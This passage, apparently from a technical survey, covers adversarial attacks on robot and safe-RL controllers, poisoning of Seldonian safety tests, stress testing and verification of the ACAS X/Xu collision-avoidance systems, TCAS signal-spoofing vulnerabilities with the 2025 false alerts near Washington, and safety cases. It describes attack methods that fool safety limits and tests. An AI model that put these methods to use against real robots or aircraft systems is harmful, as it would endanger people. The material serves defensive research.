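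Robustness did not transfer in the opposite direction, from natural variation to attack, in *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The attack pasted a square covering about 5% of the image into a robot's camera views. On the long LIBERO tasks, the OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded in 91% of runs without a patch, 80% with a patch of random pixels and 9% with an optimised patch. On a second group of tasks, the random patch did not reduce success, while the optimised one reduced it from 94% to 20%. The random and optimised patches had the same size and position, so only their pixel values differed.

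Wu and colleagues also removed the patch partway through and let the robot continue with clean images. After about two seconds of attack, the robot completed 36.2% of the long tasks, compared with 95.7% after a random patch and 89.9% after random movement errors as large as those the attack had caused. When the random errors kept the same direction throughout, it still completed 87.0%. A persistent error in an arbitrary direction does much less harm than one that fits the situation, because a robot arm can move in many directions and its task changes as it goes. In the simplest linear loop, by contrast, a constant push was the worst possible disturbance.

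The researchers then trained the policy further and tested it with new patches made by the same method, in runs that it could still have completed without the patch. Training on images with random changes like those a camera might produce left the success rate unchanged at 7.7%. Training on images with optimised patches raised it to 48.7% when the new policy took over after 0.4 seconds of attack. The rate was 21.8% when the new policy took over after two seconds, because by then the arm was often in a position from which it could not finish in the time left.

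## Controllers trained to respect safety limits: how false readings and corrupted data break them

Most of the policies discussed so far were trained only to maximize reward, so a crash mattered only because it lowered the reward. An engineer who wants a robot to stay below a certain speed can make that limit a separate requirement in training. The resulting policies usually stay within their limits in undisturbed simulation. But a policy often gets the most reward by running just inside the limit, where a small error in its readings can push the robot over it.

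### Reward with a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning, often called safe reinforcement learning, keeps two scores. The reward measures progress on the task, and the cost counts violations such as collisions or steps above a speed limit. If $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ are the expected discounted totals for policy $\pi$, training looks for

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le\kappa,$$

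where $\kappa$ is the cost limit. A common method puts a price on each violation. The training algorithm raises the price while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it again when the policy complies. The limit applies to the average, so with a limit of 5 violations per run, a policy that commits 50 in one run out of ten and none in the others still complies.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove that the best policy within a safety limit has a cost equal to that limit whenever some policy over the limit would earn more reward. Suppose the limit on average cost is 5 and the safe policy thought to be best has a cost of 2. An unsafe policy earns more reward but has a cost of 32. Using the unsafe policy in one run out of ten and the safe one in the rest gives an average cost of exactly 5 and a higher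 average reward, so the safe policy was not the best.

A policy can also have a cost of zero while running very close to a limit. A car that holds its speed at 1.49 metres per second under a limit of 1.5 has a cost of zero, but if its speed sensor reads 2% low, it will drive at 1.52 and break the limit at every step. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) uses a measure that shows how close a policy comes to the limit. For a rule that a speed must always stay below $d$, the measure is the smallest value of $d$ minus the actual speed during the run. It is 0.01 for the car at 1.49 metres per second and 0.5 for a car that keeps to 1 metre per second, although both have a cost of zero.

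### Random and chosen errors on six tasks

Liu and colleagues trained three simulated robots, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", on two tasks each. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for covering distance between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns the most reward by following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area. The cost limit was 5 per episode, and episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps.

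At every step, Liu and colleagues added an error to each reading, of up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. They either drew the errors at random or chose them with one of two attacks. One attack picks the errors that most increase the policy's estimated future cost, and the other picks those that most increase its estimated future reward. Both require a copy of the policy and of the networks that make these estimates.

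| Task | Cost, undisturbed | Cost, random errors | Cost, cost-raising attack | Cost, reward-raising attack | Reward, undisturbed → reward-raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 → 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 → 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 → 122 |
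| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 → 232 |

Random errors pushed four of the six policies over their limit, so these policies were unsafe even without an attacker. Deliberately chosen errors did more harm on every task, though how much more varied widely. On Ant-Run, random errors hardly changed the cost, while the reward-raising attack multiplied it by more than ninety, so testing only with random noise would have missed this weakness.

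The reward-raising attack works because any policy that earns more than the best permitted one must break the limit, or it would be the best permitted policy. False readings that raise an optimal policy's reward therefore always push its cost above the limit. Trained policies are only approximately optimal, but the Car-Run result fits this explanation well. The car earned 11% more reward, which on this task means it covered more ground, and its cost was 184 in a run of 200 steps.

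This makes the attack hard to notice. Operators usually monitor progress and set an alarm for low performance, because it is hard to decide what level would be suspiciously high. Safety violations may produce no signal until something collides. On two tasks, however, the attack reduced reward, by 34% on Car-Circle and 83% on Drone-Circle, which an ordinary alarm would probably catch.

Attacks that lower the reward can be harmless by comparison, like the reward-minimising adversary that left ANYmal standing. Liu and colleagues tried such an attack on four tasks, and the cost stayed below the limit in all of them. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a self-driving car arrive late but doesn't make it hit anything.

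### Noise training and attack training with the same budget

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on random errors and on deliberately chosen ones. Both kinds of error affected the readings and had the same size limit, so this is close to a clean test of whether protection against one kind carries over to the other. In the table, "attack" means the more harmful of the two attacks.

| Task | Trained on random errors: cost under random / attack | Trained on reward-raising errors: cost under random / attack | Undisturbed reward lost through attack training |
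|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 1.0 / 183.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 1.2 / 33.3 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 2.0 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 1.6 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 2.1 / 95.2 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 7.3 / 23.3 | 0.0 / 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 3.7 / 54.5 | 0.5 / 5.7 | 34% |

Training on errors chosen by an attacker also protected controllers against random errors on every task. Training on random errors gave at most partial protection against attacks. It reduced the damage from attacks on Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle but made little difference on the other three tasks. On Car-Run, it removed 94% of the damage from random errors but none of the damage from an attack.

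Attack training reduced the undisturbed reward by 11% to 49%. Some of the protection may come from staying further from the limit. A Car-Run policy trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, and no adversary earned 509 points, close to the attack-trained policy's 498. Its cost under the cost-raising attack was 27, compared with 184 for the ordinary policy and almost zero for the attack-trained one. Slower driving could therefore explain much of the improvement on this task, though the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

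Training a policy on attacks can guarantee that it stays within its safety limit only if the search for attacks finds the most harmful false readings, and here it sometimes did not. A Car-Circle policy trained on the cost-raising attack had a cost of 1.4 under that attack but 9.0 under the reward-raising attack.

### An attacker without a copy of the controller

Few outside attackers would have access to the controller's own networks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who starts with only 20 recordings of the controller doing its task safely and a simulation of the same task. The attacker can read the sensor values at each step and alter them before they reach the controller, but cannot inspect the controller or send it test inputs, and does not know the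 safety rules.

The table gives average costs on four tasks, in runs of up to 300 steps with errors of up to 0.10 in each reading. The last column shows how much harm the attack did when it could also use the controller's network.

| Task | Undisturbed | Random errors | Attack from recordings | Attack with the controller's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
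| Car-Run | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

Keeping the network secret hardly protected the car. It protected the drone better, and on Drone-Run the attack built from recordings did less harm than random errors. Across five tasks, each tested at three error sizes, this attack did more harm than random errors in 12 of the 15 combinations. When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different safe policy for the same task, instead of the controller under attack, the typical damage was almost unchanged.

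Their results also explain why a total cost can be misleading. On Drone-Circle, larger errors raised the share of steps in which the drone broke its limit from 9% to 26%, but they also cut short as many as 94% of runs. A drone that crashes soon after the start has little time to break the limit, which may be why Drone-Circle had such low attack costs in the 2022 experiments.

Fan and colleagues then attacked a real mobile robot driving round an indoor track. During training, its policy was allowed to break a speed limit in up to 5% of steps, and it did so in 4.2% of steps when undisturbed. The policy receives 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, plus the robot's speed and turning rate. The attack from recordings drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 steps. The robot stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random errors of the same size and in all 20 undisturbed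 runs.

Five runs are too few to rule out even a 45% chance of leaving the track under random errors. A second test, which doubled the size of the errors and gave the attack access to the policy's network, is more convincing. The attack succeeded in all 9 runs, while random errors of the same size caused no exits in 9 runs. All these errors entered after the software had summarised the image, so the attacker would already have to be inside the robot's perception system. Nobody has shown that a change in lighting or a sticker on the wall could produce the same errors.

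The attack also worked well against controllers that Liu and colleagues had trained to resist disturbances. On Car-Circle, the policies trained on noise or attacks had safety costs between 65 and 72, compared with 97 for the ordinary policy. Under random errors of the same size, their costs were between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the ordinary policy, so testing only with random errors would have greatly overstated their protection. On Drone-Run, both attack-trained policies did worse than the ordinary one. These tests used errors two to four times as large as those in training, so the failures occurred outside the range the training was meant to cover.

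Another defence penalises a policy for acting differently when its readings are false. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, one version lowered the Car-Circle cost from 97 to 0.8. But in earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained in the same way had a cost of 91 under the cost-raising attack, even though the errors in the readings were half as large. Fan and colleagues tested a single trained policy, while Liu and colleagues' result is an average over five. The defence may have stopped one way of searching for harmful false readings without removing the policy's weakness to them.

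### A guarantee that relies on honest records

Seldonian algorithms, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, offer a different kind of safety guarantee. They improve an existing policy using records of its past use, and they limit the probability that the new policy is worse. In the version that Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, examine, the promise is

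$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge J(\pi_{\text{old}})\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected return and $\delta$ is usually 0.05 or 0.01.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual procedure for a Seldonian algorithm. The algorithm splits the records in two, picks a candidate policy with one part and tests it on the other. If the test cannot confirm with enough confidence that the candidate is safe, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) applies this procedure to insulin doses for diabetes, requiring that dangerously low blood sugar not become more common. In simulation, a standard algorithm always proposed a new policy, while the Seldonian one often kept the doctor's existing settings until it had roughly 100 to 150 days of data.

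The safety test has to judge the new policy from records of the old one. It therefore multiplies each recorded return by a weight, which is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. A record of something that the new policy would do far more often counts for much more. From the average of $n$ weighted returns, the test subtracts a margin for chance,

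$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $b$ is the largest value that a weighted return can have. The new policy passes if the result is at least $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$.

All of this assumes that the records are genuine. Ozisik and Thomas considered an attacker who adds false records so that an inferior policy passes. They tested this in a grid-world, where an agent walks to the opposite corner of a three-by-three grid, and in an FDA-approved insulin simulator. Each test used 1,500 genuine records and a new policy known to be worse than the existing one. The new policy's expected return was 0.728 against 0.797 in the grid-world, and 0.145 against 0.218 in the insulin simulator.

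A single false record was enough in both tasks when the weights were calculated in a common way that divides each one by the total. One record with an enormous weight then determines almost the entire estimate. If the 1,500 genuine weights add up to 1,500 and the false one is 150,000, the false record has 99% of the influence.

The other version, which does not divide by the total, needed 49 false records, or 3.2% of the data. The formula for the margin explains the number. Each false record can add $b/(n+k)$ to the average, where $k$ is the number of false records, and the margin is also proportional to $b$. When $b$ is very large it cancels out, and the bad policy passes once

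$$k>\sqrt{\frac{(n+k)\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

With 1,500 genuine records and $\delta=0.05$, this first happens at $k=49$. With 150,000 genuine records it would take about 475 false ones, or 0.3% of the data, so collecting more data lowers the share that an attacker has to corrupt. The figure of 49 does not show that the test was well designed, because the margin was so wide that, with genuine records, the test's estimate lay far below zero in both tasks, and even an excellent new policy would have failed.

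Accidents can corrupt records too. Ozisik and Thomas suggest that 49 false records might correspond to one morning's data from a wrongly set insulin pump. But their false records combined the largest possible weight with a perfect return, and a pump fault would produce that combination only by coincidence. The experiments show how many false records an attacker needs, but not how often ordinary errors would cause a bad policy to be accepted.

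Their remedy, Panacea, caps the weights. The user states the largest number of false records that the data might contain and the largest increase $\alpha$ that those records may cause in the test's estimate, and the algorithm then calculates the cap. For 1,500 genuine records, 49 false ones and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the cap is about 3.1. With the cap in place, the version of the test that had failed at 49 false records did not pass the bad policy in either task with up to 150. The version that had failed at one false record, with $\alpha$ at 0.01, passed the bad insulin policy only after 65.

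The guarantee holds only if the user's estimate of the number of false records is high enough. It also makes real improvements harder to approve, because keeping the original promise requires the new policy's estimate to exceed the old policy's return by both $\alpha$ and the margin for chance, each about 0.1 in this example. In the grid-world, the old policy scores 0.797 and no policy can score above 1, so hardly any improvement would qualify. A large $\alpha$ avoids the problem but gives little protection. At $\alpha=1$, one false record was again enough for the insulin task.

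### Keeping room for the worst disturbance

A limit on average cost allows a controller to occasionally enter a dangerous state if it behaves well the rest of the time. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead requires safety at every step, under every disturbance within a stated set.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 12 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 14.4 metres to stop. If a slope or a tailwind can reduce that braking by up to 1 metre per second squared, it may need 18 metres. A car 16 metres from the wall would normally stop in time, but under the worst disturbance it can no longer avoid a collision. The robust invariant set contains only the states from which some policy can stay safe forever, whatever the disturbance.

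To find this set, let $h(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, here the distance to the wall. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur, if the policy $\pi$ does its best and the disturbance $\mu$ does its worst:

$$V(x)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\,\min_{t}\,h(x_t).$$

The robust invariant set consists of all states where $V$ is zero or more. Li and colleagues learn $V$ by training a policy and an adversary against each other, as RARL does, but the two compete over the smallest margin in a run instead of the total reward. A second policy then maximizes reward using only actions that keep the system inside the set. This policy may still run close to a limit, but the limit now includes room for the disturbance.

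Li and colleagues prove that their method converges to the largest possible robust invariant set when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The proof does not extend to the neural networks they use for continuous motion. In experiments on classic control tasks, their policies never violated the safety limits under disturbances from a trained adversary, while policies from other algorithms often did. Without the adversary, their policies performed about as well as the others. As with ANYmal, a better search might still find a failure.

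The larger the disturbance the engineer allows for, the earlier the car must start braking. If the disturbance could reduce braking by 3 metres per second squared instead of 1, the car would have to start braking 36 metres from the wall instead of 18. The method also covers only disturbances to the physical system, and the policy always receives the true state. A car whose sensors report 20 metres when the wall is 16 metres away would brake too late, so the method does not guarantee safety under the false readings in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

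### A certificate for false readings

Liu and colleagues also derive a bound that does cover false readings. It needs no search, and it holds for every error up to size $\varepsilon$, random or chosen. Let $L$ be the most that the policy's action probabilities can change per unit of change in the readings, $C$ the highest cost of a single step, and $p$ the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. If the policy meets its limit $\kappa$ without disturbance, its cost under false readings is at most

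$$\kappa+2L\varepsilon C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Under the bound, a policy is safer when it is less sensitive to its readings, the errors are smaller and it stays farther from unsafe states. But the bound is too loose to be of much use as a certificate for a particular robot. With the discount factor of 0.995 from the experiments and a cost of at most one per step, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200. For a limit of 5, the bound passes 200 once $L\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.0012. With reading errors of 0.05, it therefore guarantees nothing unless a one-unit change in the readings alters the action probabilities by less than 2.5 percentage points. To guarantee that errors add no more than 5 to the cost, the same change in the readings could alter the probabilities by only about 0.12 percentage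 points, and a policy that insensitive would barely respond to its sensors.

Training for low sensitivity can also prevent learning. When Liu and colleagues penalised policies for reacting to errors that raise reward, the policies earned almost no reward on Drone-Run and Ant-Circle, and about a sixth of the normal reward on Ant-Run. They attribute this to the penalty, which trains a policy to act in high-reward situations as it would in less rewarding ones, and so makes it less likely to find better behaviour.

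## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most probable failure, and false signals in the air

Engineers cannot protect an aircraft collision avoidance system by making it insensitive to its readings, because one radio reply may be the first sign of an aircraft less than a minute away. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. RTCA, an American standards body, accepted its successor, ACAS X, in September 2018 (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). Airlines did not yet have to use ACAS X when Congress took up a bill on the subject in 2026. According to the House Armed Services Committee, the bill would set up a committee on requiring the airliner version, ACAS Xa, wherever aircraft must now carry TCAS.

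### Rules, tables and networks

| System | Aircraft | Where the advice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Airliners | Rules that engineers wrote |
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | A table optimised from a probabilistic model |
| ACAS Xu | Drones | A table optimised from a probabilistic model |
| Proposed compression of ACAS Xu | Drones | Neural networks trained to imitate the table |

Only the last row lists a learned policy. TCAS II is neither learned nor optimised from a model. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes TCAS II's logic as difficult to modify.

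For ACAS X, designers describe an encounter by its state $s$: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, the speeds, the previous advice and so on. They then assign probabilities to what each aircraft may do in the next second. In a simplified public version that Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built for *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, an aircraft turns at the average rate with probability 0.5 and at each extreme rate with probability 0.25. A reward $R$ penalises near mid-air collisions heavily, and alerts and reversals of advice more lightly. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A computer fills in a score for every state and every piece of advice $a$ by repeating the update

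$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

until the scores settle. In flight, the system looks up the current state and gives the advice with the best score. This policy is the best one on average if the probabilities are right, and it carries no guarantee about the worst case.

The ACAS Xu table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out left more than two gigabytes, still too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table's scores in about a thousandth of the space. Their training penalised an error more heavily if it could change which advice scored best. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.472 in 10,000 with the table and 1.451 in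 10,000 with the networks, a difference of about 21 near collisions that could be due to chance. The networks reversed their advice slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table.

### Making improbable failures expensive

Random simulation is a slow way to find failures in a system as safe as ACAS Xa. In one set of nearly six million simulated encounters that Lee and colleagues cite, the system had a near collision about once in 5,700 encounters. A worst-case search finds failures easily, but they may be very improbable, because a program that can fly the other aircraft however it likes can simply ram. Adaptive stress testing therefore penalizes improbable inputs, whereas the adversary that toppled ANYmal could choose them without penalty.

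Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ its probability in state $s_t$, and $E$ the set of failures. The method looks for

$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\dots}\;\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{\text{end}}\in E,$$

which is the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. A reinforcement learner plays the adversary and collects the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

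Here $d$ is the miss distance, the distance between the aircraft at their closest. The learner uses it to judge which of two harmless runs came nearer to a collision. The constant $R_E$ has to be large enough that causing a failure always increases the total reward. Once the learner can cause a failure, it can increase its reward further only by making the failure more probable. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so two manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each lower the reward as much as one with a probability of 0.01.

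If the disturbances are Gaussian, the penalty for each one is half its squared size in standard deviations, plus a constant. The learner is then penalized for the power it uses, like the adversary in $H_\infty$ control. In the linear loop that keeps 0.9 of any lean at each step, with random gusts of standard deviation 1, the most probable way for the gusts to produce a lean of 9 is a series in one direction, each slightly stronger than the last, ending at 1.7. An adversary limited to pushes of 1 would instead push at full strength for 22 steps. Both sequences exploit the loop's slow recovery.

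Lee and colleagues had access to ACAS Xa only as a black box, so their learner could not read or set its internal state. Instead, the learner chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. A seed determines the random manoeuvres that follow, so the same sequence of seeds always replays the same encounter. The learner built a tree of seed sequences, ran more simulations from the branches that had scored well, and kept the highest-scoring run.

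### What the search found in ACAS X

The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, whose probabilities came from a statistical model of American radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system's vertical instructions, responding five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any change.

The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These are not failure rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision and the learner had 2,000 runs at each two-aircraft encounter and 1,000 at each three-aircraft one. With equal computing time on a laptop, random sampling found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters.

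Timing caused several of the failures. In one run, two aircraft crossed in altitude before one pilot had responded to an instruction to climb. When the pilot did climb, the aircraft was below the other one, and a reversal came too late. Most of the failures required several circumstances together, such as a sharp turn and a fast descent. Lee and colleagues judged many of these failures very unlikely in real operations.

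A more useful discovery involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level and lets them go around it. In some runs, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affects TCAS, and the teams for both systems were working on it.

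Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the learner for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these runs and TCAS alone in 39. Random simulations had ranked the two systems the same way: ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions. This is some evidence that random tests can predict the result of a search, at least when the search favours probable disturbances. But ACAS X's 28 failures came from only ten starting positions, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

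Which failure is most probable also depends on the model. The simulation left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before any instruction, so it probably made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft too likely. It also gave both systems noiseless sensors, so the search could make a pilot turn at a bad moment but could not make either system detect an aircraft that wasn't there.

### What proofs about the ACAS Xu networks cover

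Simulations test a finite number of encounters, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program for such proofs and applied it to prototype ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If each unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can decide whether any input produces forbidden advice. There are $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, far too many to check, so the program splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

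It tested ten properties, such as always advising a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Six held on every network tested, though four of these concerned only one network each. A seventh held on 41 of the 45 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on an eighth, which concerned a single network. The other two failed. The researchers judged one failure to be acceptable behaviour, while the other exposed a real disagreement between a network and the table.

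*Reluplex* also tested how far the inputs could change without changing the advice. At three of five arbitrary points on one network, changing each input by up to 0.1 never altered the advice. At the other two, some change of up to 0.05 altered it, but no change of up to 0.025 did. These proofs hold for both noise and attacks, but they cover only inputs near those five points, and only one decision at a time.

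Julian and Kochenderfer call properties like these sanity checks, because correct single decisions do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advisories instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Their method rounds the state to a grid, starts from every possible near collision and works backwards second by second to see whether an ordinary encounter could have led to it.

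Within a minute, it also found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, led to near collisions. In one, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Since the sensors were perfect and nothing disturbed the flight, the networks caused the near collisions.

Random simulation also found failures, about 17 in every 1.5 million encounters at constant altitude and roughly one in 20 million when the aircraft were also closing vertically. In the level encounters, all the random failures involved a drone flying at 452 feet per second or less, while the backward search found one at 882. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded system, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covers drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another covers only a drone at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185.

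Julian and Kochenderfer proved that simpler networks keep two aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart when each flies at one fixed speed. The proof failed once they allowed errors of up to 5% in the intruder's position, because they could no longer rule out that the network would alternate between strong left and strong right turns until the aircraft collided. Their method overestimates what can happen, so the failed proof does not mean a collision would occur, but it shows that an ordinary amount of sensor error can remove a guarantee without any attacker.

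In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the prototype networks with ACAS Xu tables. Where the table advised no action, the networks agreed in 92% to 99% of states. Where it required a turn, they agreed in only 57% to 70%. Most states need no action, so an average over all states hides the lower agreement on turns.

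Boniol and colleagues then checked the ten properties on the tables themselves, and four failed on at least one of the five tables. *Reluplex* had proved two of those four on networks. It had proved one on 41 networks, but the other, about an intruder from the left, on only one, so the second contradiction is weak. The tables may also be different versions, since the one that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million states and these have about 450 million in total. That difference may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, a proof about a network applies only to that network, not to the table it approximates.

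Neural networks may not be necessary for compressing the tables. Boniol and colleagues stored the advice from each 944-megabyte table in less than 3 megabytes, without error, by merging its repeated parts. But their version leaves out the scores, so it cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

### Aircraft that are not there

All these systems depend on their sensors, and TCAS II acts on radio signals that someone else can imitate. On 21 January 2025, the American government's cybersecurity agency released an advisory about this, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, which describes two vulnerabilities in version 7.1 and earlier (CISA, 2025).

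The first lets an attacker send signals containing false positions. Aircraft that do not exist then appear on the cockpit display and may trigger instructions to climb or descend. CISA lists no remedy for this. The second lets an attacker pose as a ground station and switch those instructions off. It works only with older transponders, the radios that answer requests from ground stations, and airlines can prevent it by replacing them or moving to ACAS X.

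The researchers who reported the vulnerabilities included a team at the University of Genoa, which says they triggered false alerts on certified airliner equipment. CISA knew of no attacks outside a laboratory and considered them unlikely because they require very specific conditions.

About six weeks later, in early March 2025, TCAS gave ten false instructions to commercial and Coast Guard aircraft near Washington's Reagan National Airport, apparently without an attack. Three aircraft broke off their landings. These figures come from a letter of 14 April by House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), which cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing. Weeks before the false alerts, a mid-air collision near the same airport had killed 67 people.

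According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, and found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those terms. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz said testing by the Secret Service and the Navy had "inadvertently" caused the alerts. According to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*, the Secret Service denied conducting such tests on 1 March, the date Cruz gave. The letter includes a question about whether the equipment was on for a test or in response to a real drone. The Department of Homeland Security had opened an internal investigation by then. In February 2026, Shepardson's *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights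 in 2025* still gave testing as the cause, citing the FAA and Cruz.

### Man-made, but not meant as an attack

If the FAA's account is right, people deliberately built the transmitter and switched it on, but nobody chose its signal to make TCAS fail. By that test, the signal counts as a natural disturbance, like a gust or a slipped sensor, even though it came from a government transmitter. A definition of security based on intent would also classify it this way. But the lack of intent does not settle who was responsible. The FAA had warned against using that frequency band, as Flying's *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts* reports, so the harm was foreseeable.

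A pilot who gets a false instruction to descend cannot tell whether interference or an attack caused it, and has a few seconds to respond in either case. Equipment that recognised false aircraft would help against both. Better decision logic alone would not, because even a perfect policy gives the wrong advice about an aircraft that does not exist. ACAS Xu allows for uncertainty by averaging its scores over several estimates of the intruder's position, but this addresses imprecise measurements of a real aircraft.

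The classification matters more for prevention. Agencies can prevent a repeat of the March alerts by staying within the agreed frequencies and announcing when they switch on their equipment. An attacker would ignore such rules and could wait for a moment when a false instruction would do the most harm.

This accident resembles an attack when engineers estimate the risk. One transmitter apparently caused all ten false instructions, so they were not independent events, as separate gusts would be. How often such accidents happen depends on how many agencies use counter-drone equipment near airports and how carefully they use it, and both can change within a year. The IEC warns that statistics often cannot supply the probability of a hostile act, and this also applies to accidents like this one, where nobody intended harm.

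Adaptive stress testing could include false aircraft if testers assigned them a probability. Testers might roughly estimate the probability of accidental interference from incident records and plans for new equipment. No such figure exists for an attacker, and a low one would mislead the search, because someone with the right radio and software may easily send a pattern of false replies that would almost never occur by chance.

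## What each kind of test can support in a safety case

Engineers have examined aircraft collision avoidance with random simulations, searches for probable failures and mathematical proofs, and each method provides different evidence. Before a controller enters service, someone has to combine such evidence to judge whether it is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning, which a regulator has to be able to check. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adopts the common definition, under which a safety case has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

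### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, note that military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear plants need explicit safety cases. Their basic structure for a safety case, taken from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that links the two.

Suppose a manufacturer claims its walking robot will fall at most once in 1,000 hours of work in a particular warehouse. The evidence is a log of 3,000 hours of tests without a fall. The argument is that the floors, loads and operators in the tests resembled those in the warehouse. An assessor can accept the log and still reject the argument, for instance because every test took place on dry concrete.

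Bloomfield and colleagues examined how security changes an existing safety case, using an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The hazards stay the same. An infusion pump, for example, can still deliver too much of a drug. But engineers may have to revise their estimates of how likely a hazard is to cause an accident, because those estimates assumed that nobody was trying to cause one. The safety case therefore needs an explicit threat model.

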